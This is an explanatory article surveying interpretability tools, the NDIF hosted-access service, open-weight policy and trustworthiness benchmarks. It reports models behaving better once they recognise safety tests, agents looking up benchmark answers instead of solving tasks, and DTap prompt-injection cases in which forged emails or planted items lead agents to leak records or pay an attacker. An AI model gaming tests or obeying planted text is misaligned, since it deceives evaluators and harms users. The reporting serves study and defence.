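Someone whose loan application a bank's software rejects wants to know which facts about them mattered and whether the explanation is accurate, not how the model's attention heads work. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard and Been Kim at Google proposed three ways to test explanations. The most demanding gives them to the people who will use them, such as doctors making a diagnosis, and measures whether they do the job better. A less demanding test gives ordinary volunteers a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will do from the explanation. The least demanding involves no people and scores a formal property, such as how few rules the explanation needs. The less demanding tests are useful only if their scores predict results in the more demanding ones, and an explanation with few rules can still be wrong.

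Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, explain a single decision by making altered copies of a person's record, running them through the model and seeing which changes affect the result. LIME fits a simple formula to the results, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among the inputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack at UC Irvine, Hima Lakkaraju at Harvard and their colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the altered copies.

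Suppose a lender's program approves people in group 0 and rejects people in group 1. Each record also lists the person's monthly income, yearly income and whether they applied online. In a genuine record, yearly income is always 12 times monthly income. The explainer changes each field separately, so its copies almost always break that rule. The lender can therefore write a program that decides by group when the incomes match and by online application when they don't. This is how the explainer's copies come out under an openly biased program and under the disguised one:

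| Group | Applied online | Openly biased program | Disguised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Approve | Reject |
| 0 | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| 1 | No | Reject | Reject |
| 1 | Yes | Reject | Approve |

If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the formula that fits the open program is 1 − group, which exposes the bias. The formula that fits the disguised program is "applied online", with a weight of zero on group, even though that program still rejects every real applicant from group 1.

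Slack and Lakkaraju's team trained a classifier to recognise the altered copies instead of using a rule like the one about income. With it they hid a model's dependence on race, and they found LIME easier to fool than SHAP. An auditor can catch the lender in the example by changing only the group in genuine records, which leaves the incomes consistent. But the auditor must already suspect that the lender uses group, and real data has many such relationships that a tester could break by accident.

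Explanations can mislead even when no one is being dishonest. Lakkaraju's group later interviewed data scientists and found that different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that some maps of which pixels mattered to an image classifier still look sensible after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, and that people can change such maps without changing the prediction.

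### Harvard's wider programme

Harvard has built a larger programme around this research. Its Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together, provides funding and a large computing cluster. In 2025, Wattenberg, Viégas and Bau's groups started ARBOR, an open project on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers post questions and partial results publicly before they have a finished paper.

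Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, teaches a Harvard seminar on AI safety that combines his lectures with guest speakers and student experiments. Cakar, a student who wrote up one session, describes a guest lecture by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Barak added that it is easy to think up a story about a model that makes you believe you understand it, and then to find that the same thing doesn't happen in other models. His warning applies to interpretability as much as to security.

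### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested a great many points without correcting for the number of tests. If you test 1,000 unrelated measurements and accept any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass.

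The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with a language model whose weights are random. Some of the model's activations correlate with whether a film review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. A standard correction removes the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it reads, which the probe can use. The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If the real network scores higher than all 20 randomized copies, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%.

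Othello-GPT passes this kind of check, because Li and Hopkins's team also probed an untrained network and found a large gap between it and the trained one. But the paper also argues that some interpretability questions have no single answer. If a network contains two separate routes that each produce the right output, one researcher could keep only the first and report it as the mechanism, while another could do the same with the second. Switching off either route alone changes nothing, which could suggest that neither matters. Studies of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and some causal methods can produce explanations even for random networks.

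The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, with their uncertainty, and use more varied interventions to narrow them down. It exempts exploratory work, which is reasonable because researchers need a hypothesis before they can test one.

### Usefulness or full understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, second networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept improving the technical scores without learning whether the features were useful. They predicted that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but when they tested this on a practical task, the classifiers mostly did no better.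 Sparse autoencoders did help people discover things they weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal.

The team now starts from a concrete task and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to find a direction for that recognition, then subtracted it from the model's activations, much as the Harvard team had added a direction for truth. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that in such experiments the change itself could cause some of the misbehaviour.

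In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Google DeepMind treats full understanding as uncertain rather than impossible, and holds that work toward it should have to show results on real tasks, like any other research.

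In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that a full understanding of models may be much closer than the field thinks. Researchers had largely given up on reading individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A 2022 paper by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard noted that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in language models. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

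In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the evidence for this, some of which he helped produce. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, he now thinks it detected a V shape that both have. He also trained a model of the same design with ordinary improvements, and says nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction they can fire, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem odd have expanded on what they first detected. For example, one that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

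Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence. It reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire, and it compares neurons with random directions, the sort of control recommended in the salmon paper. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

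Critics doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a label for every neuron doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Readable neurons would still make that problem easier to study. Google DeepMind's kind of test could settle whether they help with safety, for instance by checking whether a detector built from labelled neurons catches the hidden beliefs that Cooney's probes missed.

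## Shared infrastructure for studying open models

Cammarata's neuron counts came from Qwen3-32B, which a well-equipped lab can run on its own machines. Most academics can't run much larger models, even when anyone can download the weights. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory holds about 40 billion weights in the usual 16-bit format, so Llama 3.1 70B needs two processors and Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11. Those 11 are usually in more than one machine, and researchers then have to make their experiments work across all of them.

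### How far research lags behind the models

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined the 184 papers, out of 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research, that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight language models. For each paper they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models existed by then.

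The team, based mostly at David Bau's lab at Northeastern, also found that in 2019 and 2020 the median open model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. In 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The ratio varied widely in between, reaching 67.7 in one year, so the trend is rough.

The survey shows a gap but not its cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues blame hardware and engineering, which is plausible for models above 70 billion parameters. That explanation is less convincing for the papers that used very weak models, because a lab with one or two good processors could have studied something better. Some researchers probably chose small models because they were enough to try out a new method.

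### What the service consists of

Northeastern's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models running on shared machines and lets researchers examine and change their activations over the internet. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded it $9 million in 2024. NSF planned for the service to use DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre, NCSA, with 608 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. The project also includes NNsight, a free software library for writing experiments, and a training programme run with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges.

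Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain the system with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Given the text "The truth is the", the model normally continues with "truth". If a researcher sets three neurons in one middle layer to 10 at the last token, the model writes "lie" instead.

The researcher writes this in PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers use, inside a marked block of code. At this point NNsight has downloaded only a description of the model, without its weights, and it records each operation instead of carrying it out. It can also check whether the shapes of the lists of numbers match, which catches many mistakes before the model runs.

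When the block ends, NNsight turns the recorded operations into an intervention graph, a list of linked steps. The graph connects to the model through getters, which copy values out of the model's calculation, and setters, which write values back in. In the example, one getter takes the activations entering the last step of the layer's feed-forward part. The next steps select the three neurons at the last token and set their values to 10, and a setter puts the result back. A second getter takes the model's final scores, which the researcher has marked to be saved.

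The graph can't contain loops. For example, an experiment can't read layer 20 and use the result to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

Setting `remote=True` in the code sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. A router there passes it to the machines that already hold the model. If the model is split across several processors, each one gets the whole graph, and they reassemble any activation the experiment touches before changing it and dividing it up again. When the model reaches a getter or setter, it carries out the researcher's steps and then continues. Only the saved values go back to the researcher's computer, which then finds the token with the highest score, "lie".

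Sending back so little saves time because activations are large. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens. Downloading them at 60 megabytes per second takes about 22 seconds. A researcher who wants one number from each run can compute it on the server and download only that. A researcher can also train a probe on a 405-billion-parameter model in a single request and download only the finished probe.

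### Many users on one model

NDIF's users all share one copy of a model, whereas researchers on an ordinary cluster reserve whole machines and load their own. To protect the shared copy, the server prevents users from changing the weights and accepts only operations from an approved list.

People can still imitate a change to the weights. ROME, the Northeastern method for editing facts, adds the product of two lists of numbers, u and a, to a table of weights W. For any input k, the edited table returns

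(W + uaᵀ)k = Wk + u(aᵀk)

A user can therefore add u(aᵀk) to the layer's output instead of changing W. This has the same effect on the user's own run and does not affect other users' runs.

Anthropic has had an internal system for similar experiments, Garçon, since at least 2021. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, so sharing a model would be unsafe and each user needs a separate copy. NDIF's stricter rules make sharing possible, but users have to wait their turn. In a test with up to 100 simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B on one processor, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. The NDIF team planned to combine several users' requests into one run.

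### When remote running pays

The team timed the service against a private cluster using activation patching, which replaces chosen activations. Bau's lab also used this technique to trace facts. Each request covered 32 short texts. The table gives times in seconds for three of Meta's older OPT models and for Llama 3.1 70B, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Model | Loading, cluster | Setup, NDIF | One request, cluster | One request, NDIF | Requests before the cluster catches up |
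|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 4 |
| OPT 13B | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 16 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 | About 114 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote running saves time for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. In their measurements, the saving comes entirely from not having to load the model, since every request took longer on NDIF. Someone who loads a model once and runs thousands of requests would finish sooner on a private cluster. NDIF is more useful to people who don't have a private cluster, and to those who run a few requests, think about the results and come back later.

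They also compared NDIF with Petals, a network in which volunteers' computers each hold a few layers of a model and pass activations along. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer, wait for them to be changed and receive them back. The team tested private copies of both systems on a single server, so the result doesn't show how Petals performs across many volunteers' computers.

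### The service in 2026

NDIF is free and open to the public, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded computers to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't program can run experiments in a browser.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports more than 110 published papers that used the service or the NNsight library, and more than 1,200 members in its online community. These figures come from the project itself and don't separate papers that needed the shared machines from those that only used NNsight locally. The page lists 32 processors for the service, compared with DeltaAI's 608 chips. Eight are H200s in one machine and 24 are older A40s spread evenly across six machines, all part of Delta, DeltaAI's sister system.

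This limits what it can offer at any one time. The eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and Llama 3.1 405B takes up 0.8, so DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, can't fit beside it. NDIF lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot" and the two larger models as "warm", which seems to mean that the service loads the warm models on request. The first user of a warm model therefore loses the advantage shown in the table. If loading time keeps growing in proportion to size, Llama 3.1 405B would take about four minutes to load, which is still a short wait for someone who couldn't otherwise run it at all.

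NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. But the two largest language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so researchers who use them are again studying models well behind the best open ones.

Public money pays for all of this. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million of the $9 million, up from $1.6 million at the start, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award ends on 30 April 2028. NDIF also uses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing and has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

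### Faster tools

Newer tools compete more with the NNsight library than with NDIF, because their users must supply their own processors. Most of these tools build on vLLM, which companies use to serve models to many customers and which is much faster than standard research software.

vLLM-Lens comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Its developers wanted to study the largest open models, partly because a 2026 study had found signs that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 recognised when someone was testing it, and no such signs in smaller models. They ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5 in under five minutes, using 16 processors in four machines. In another test, on a 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight then available for vLLM. A newer version of NNsight, still in development, matched it on one processor but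 took 1.9 times as long on four. The developers optimised and tested vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, which may have favoured it. It also does less than NNsight. At its release it could only read and change the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, so it couldn't have set the three neurons in the "truth" example.

Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore models' internal features, released the software interp-engine on 31 August 2026. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that it processes text over 40 times as fast as the standard research software on a large DeepSeek model. The comparison doesn't include NNsight. The software gives access to 34 points inside a model and uses the same names for them in every model design.

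Two models may do the same calculation in a layer but label it differently, so code written for one fails on the other. Some older tools avoid this by rewriting every model in their own format, which can introduce errors. *nnterp* (2025) describes a set of common names built on NNsight. It keeps the original model code and tests that the names point to the right places. Lin's team checked interp-engine against other tools on more than 50 models and found several that gave wrong outputs. Such errors can make experiments on a model's internals unreliable, and a wrong activation can look as convincing as a right one.

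### A third kind of access

Bau has argued since 2024 that the way NDIF works should become a standard for commercial models too. His memo of 4 July 2024, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), begins with the problems of the two usual choices, keeping a model closed or releasing its weights. When a company keeps its model closed, outside scientists can't examine how it works, so society may be unprepared for problems the company didn't foresee. A company that releases the weights can't take them back. Bau's example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people have used to make sexual images of children. Its developer, Stability AI, has no practical way to stop this because copies are widespread.

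Under hosted access, outsiders could read and change a model's activations on someone else's servers without ever receiving the weights. The four kinds of access compare like this:

| | Read outputs | Read and change activations | Copy weights | Inspect training data | Developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or paid interface | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hosted access to internals | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
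| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Fully open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In March 2025 Bau, Tom McGrath of the start-up Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT sent the US government a version of this argument for its AI Action Plan, recast as a case for American dominance. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, they compare closed AI companies to AOL, which once controlled millions of Americans' internet access, and argue that AOL lost to companies like Google, which made the open web understandable. They also warn that researchers studying reasoning models were concentrating on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its own models.

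They asked for long-term funding for projects such as NDIF, for a standards working group at the federal agency NIST, and for government computers reserved for interpretability. Bau directs NDIF and Goodfire sells interpretability work, so two of the four had a direct interest in the funding request.

The point about DeepSeek was the strongest because it described what researchers were already doing, but it has weakened now that OpenAI has released open-weight models of its own. The AOL comparison is less convincing, because Google succeeded by organising other people's web pages and kept its own search engine secret. The four also write that people can always open up an AI system and inspect its calculations. People can inspect the numbers, but reading them is far from understanding them, as Hilton's reply to Cammarata suggests.

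### Would it work for closed models?

No company with closed models appears to have adopted the standard. Every model on NDIF's lists has open weights, and NDIF still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black-box services. Engineering is probably not the main obstacle, since Anthropic built a similar tool, Garçon, for its own staff years ago. A company that let outsiders study its model's internals would have to pay for the computing, would reveal something about how the model works, and might be held accountable for what they found.

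Theft is the most obvious worry, and Bau's answer is to limit how much data can leave the service. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 200 days, and someone would notice. Hiding the weights isn't enough by itself, because many steps in a network multiply an input x by a table of weights W. A user who can choose x could set it to (1, 0, 0, …), then (0, 1, 0, …), and read off W one column at a time. The download limit still works against this attack because the outputs contain as many numbers as W does, though a thief could copy more within the limit by rounding the numbers.

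The limit does little to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs, because a billion tokens of text take up only about four gigabytes. Companies that sell access to a chatbot already face this risk, and access to activations could make copying more efficient.

A company also has to trust whoever holds its weights. Bau proposed hosts with no stake in the competition, starting with the NSF service, and NDIF's external advisers all come from universities and academic computing centres. But a neutral host can still be hacked, and a university cluster holding a leading company's weights would be a prime target. The company could instead run NDIF's free software on its own servers. This would keep the weights in-house, but the company would decide who gets access and could shut out critics, as companies already can with outside evaluators.

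Hosted access prevents some misuse and makes other kinds easier. A host can suspend a user, record what people do and replace a model that turns out to be dangerous, none of which is possible after a download. However, someone who can change activations can also suppress a model's refusals, which an ordinary chatbot customer can't do directly. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that their tools could help people exploit models' weaknesses. A host for a powerful closed model would need to screen the results it returns as well as its users. NDIF's record provides little evidence about these risks, because anyone who wanted to misuse its models could download them instead.

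### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. More signed over the weekend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI had signed, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not.

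The signatories share Bau's worry about secrecy but draw a different conclusion. In the text posted by Microsoft (2026), they argue that a few closed models create "single points of failure", while open weights let many people find weaknesses and build safeguards. They add that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace.

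Their main comparison is with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison holds for a business that wants to keep its open model safe, since it will install fixes. But someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install them. They can keep the old copy and remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning, as the Princeton experiments showed. Scrutiny of open weights therefore does much more to protect honest users than to prevent misuse.

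Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes the Olmo models, argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that open weights are not enough for science and that training data, code and the intermediate versions saved during training should also be released. In one example, researchers used the data and saved versions of Olmo 3 to show that reworded copies of test questions in the training text can make models look better than they are. NDIF or an ordinary open-weight release would not have been enough for that study, because a model's activations don't show what text it was trained on. Others used Olmo to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff is accurate. The argument is strong for research, but full openness also gives people who want to misuse a model everything that open weights do, and Ai2 says little about that.

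Others want limits on releasing the most capable weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, proposes tiers in which stronger models have to meet stricter conditions before release and some weights might eventually go only to verified users. This would not affect small models or most of the research in the Northeastern survey. The thresholds are hard to set because a limit in one country doesn't bind developers in another, and a single leaked copy defeats the restriction.

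Hosted access would fit the top tier better than giving weights to verified users, who could leak them, because a host can withdraw access. NDIF already does a limited identity check through a login service for universities and research institutions. The check establishes where someone works or studies, which is enough for Llama 3.1 but would not be enough for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

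## Testing trustworthiness, and testing the tests

Proposals to make a model's release depend on its safety need some way to measure safety. A team led from Bo Li's group at Illinois, with members at Stanford, Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety and Microsoft, built *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the first broad tests for chatbots. It compared fixed March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and included several small open models. All of those models are now obsolete, but later tests have kept much of the design.

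### From prompt to score

DecodingTrust covers eight aspects of trustworthiness, which the team called perspectives. In most of them, the team asked ordinary questions and then harder ones meant to mislead the model:

| Perspective | Ordinary questions | Misleading or hostile versions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue a piece of text | The same, with instructions to ignore the rules and be rude |
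| Stereotype bias | Agree or disagree with a stereotype | The same, with instructions to be biased against a group |
| Adversarial robustness | An existing set of altered texts | New alterations designed to fool open models |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Text in unusual styles, such as Shakespeare's | Worked examples from unrelated subjects |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | A task with no examples | The same task after examples with false patterns or hidden triggers |
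| Privacy | Keep personal details from earlier in a conversation secret | The same, after examples of revealing them |
| Machine ethics | Judge whether an action is wrong | The same, with jailbreaks or excuses ("it was unintentional") |
| Fairness | Make predictions about people from different groups | The same, after examples that favour one group |

In the toxicity test, each prompt is an unfinished piece of text that the model has to continue. Because models pick words partly at random, the team collected 25 continuations of each prompt. Perspective API, an online tool that detects abusive language, scored each one from 0 to 1, and the team kept only the highest score. If 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.6, the prompt scores 0.6. This is a demanding standard, because a rare lapse is much more likely to turn up in 25 continuations than in one.

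The team used four sets of roughly 1,200 prompts. Two came from a standard collection, one harmless and one chosen to provoke abuse, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the other two. The team ran every set with a neutral system prompt and again with one that told the model to ignore OpenAI's policy. To get the final score, they averaged the worst-case results, subtracted the average from 1 and multiplied by 100, so higher is better:

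| System prompt | Prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Harmless | 87 | 89 | 86 |
| Neutral | Provocative | 63 | 62 | 75 |
| Neutral | Written by GPT-3.5 | 82 | 76 | 77 |
| Neutral | Written by GPT-4 | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Hostile | Harmless | 24 | 9 | 82 |
| Hostile | Provocative | 14 | 6 | 79 |
| Hostile | Written by GPT-3.5 | 14 | 6 | 80 |
| Hostile | Written by GPT-4 | 14 | 5 | 80 |
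| **Average** | | **47** | **41** | **80** |

The two GPT models did about equally well with the neutral system prompt, but both failed badly with the hostile one, GPT-4 more completely. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests, but it was easier to mislead across several perspectives. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it followed all instructions more precisely, including bad ones. Their explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from outside, because the models differed in many other ways.

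Small changes in wording also mattered. The models could reveal a secret told to them "confidentially" but keep one told "in confidence". They protected Social Security numbers well but other personal details less well. Li told UChicago Computer Science that OpenAI had evidently trained the models to protect those numbers, but that developers can't list everything a model should protect.

### What an average hides

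Hugging Face turned DecodingTrust into a public leaderboard. According to *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, users could submit open models, while Hugging Face generally chose which closed ones to include. The article describes a similar leaderboard that ranked models by average score. Ranking the models in the DecodingTrust paper the same way would put the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (74.7) above GPT-3.5 (72.5) and GPT-4 (69.2), although Llama 2 scored 41 on machine ethics and GPT-4 scored 77.

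The fairness score measures the gap between groups in how often a model makes a positive prediction, such as that someone has a high income. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap and scores 100, even if most of its predictions are wrong. Four of the six small open models scored exactly 100, probably for this reason, while GPT-4 scored 64.

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to models that generate images from text and models that answer questions about images. The team, again from Illinois, Chicago, Berkeley and elsewhere, tested safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy and the two kinds of robustness. No model did best at everything. When asked where recent street photographs were taken, GPT-4o named the right city for 60% of them and the right ZIP code for 27%, and models rarely refused such requests.

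Counting refusals distorts jailbreak scores, and it proved misleading for images too. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, accepted 50% of openly harmful requests, and 12% of its results were harmful. Disguising the requests, for example as fiction, raised acceptance to 95%, but only 11% of the results were harmful. Counting refusals alone would have shown a large drop in safety.

### Tests that go out of date

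*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes DecodingTrust and similar tests as snapshots in time. Fixed questions also get into later models' training data. TrustGen, a project led from Notre Dame with Li and Berkeley's Dawn Song among its many authors, generates new questions instead. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. The first collects raw material, partly by browsing the web, the second turns it into test cases, and the third rewords them so that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing. The ICLR conference published *TrustGen* in 2026.

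The 2025 version scored 19 language models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, robustness, machine ethics and advanced AI risk. Their averages ranged from 74.9 to 82.8. Huang and colleagues concluded that the best open models had nearly caught up with closed ones, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.4 and GPT-4o 82.6. But 16 of the 19 models have the same score for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, and the averages include both scores, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

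### Checking what an agent did

Li said in AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024) that her group planned to test agents next. An agent can refuse a request in its reply even though it has already done the damage, so a judge that only reads replies isn't enough. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and wrote a program for each task that checks what changed. If the attacker's goal is a payment, the program checks whether the payment went through.

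The tasks come from 14 domains: office workflows, customer relationship management, customer service, travel, programming, web browsing, research, file systems, Windows, macOS, finance, law, telecoms and medicine. Of the 6,682 tasks, 2,806 are ordinary work. In 1,878 the user is the attacker, and in 1,998 an outsider tries to hijack an honest user's agent.

Attackers can write the request itself, tamper with the description of a tool or with a "skill" (a package of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of job), or plant text in the environment, such as an email or a product review. They can also combine these methods. In one example, the attacker forges an email thread in which the user seems to have approved sharing customer records, and the agent sends the records out. Another attack spreads harmless-looking items across email, Slack and a calendar. Together, these items lead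 the agent to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker and then pay that contact a deposit.

A separate AI agent wrote the attacks. It had up to ten tries at each goal and learned from every failure. The team then ran the successful attacks on eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it uses them:

| Framework and model | Outsider's attack succeeds | Malicious user succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
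|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

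When the team stated the malicious goals plainly, almost all the agents refused. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust, but GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw resisted outsiders better and was nearly as good against malicious users. GPT-OSS-120B's low figure for outsiders' attacks partly reflects incompetence, since it also failed most ordinary tasks and often couldn't finish the harmful ones.

Attacks succeeded less often through text in an agent's environment than through its own tools and skills. Against GPT-5.4, 22.2% of attacks through the environment succeeded, compared with 83.3% of those through skills, although the skill results for several agents are consistent with a sample of only 18 tasks. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful action before refusing, perhaps because these frameworks send several commands at once. A test that checked only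 the final message could have counted these cases as safe.

The attack success rates measure how well attacks transfer. The attacking agent practised on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, and the team kept only attacks that worked there, which probably makes similar agents look more vulnerable. Several of the researchers, including Li and Song, are also affiliated with the security company Virtue AI, which helped fund the work.

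### Leaked answers

A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton, collects reports from 17 fields of data leakage, in which information that a model shouldn't have gets into its training. For example, if a hospital has two scans of each patient and sorts all the scans at random into a training set and a test set, many patients will have a scan in each, and a model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. In studies that predicted civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat a simple statistical method that was decades old, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

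In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), they and their Princeton colleagues found related problems in tests of agents. On a popular programming test, simple methods such as asking a model to try again matched elaborate agents at much lower cost. One leading web agent included instructions written for particular tasks in the test, which would not help with other tasks.

In response, the group built a shared system for running such tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Using hundreds of virtual machines at once cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The leaderboard reports cost alongside accuracy, which can change the choice of model. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% for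 about a fifth of the price. In most of the runs that compared shorter and longer reasoning, longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

The team also used a language model to search the agents' logs for odd behaviour. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Scores alone would count the first as a success and the second as an ordinary mistake. The logs also showed data leakage in one of the ready-made agents the team had used for airline customer service, and the team threw out that agent's results. On another benchmark, some models scored lower when told not to guess, because they withheld correct answers they weren't sure of.

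### Faulty graders

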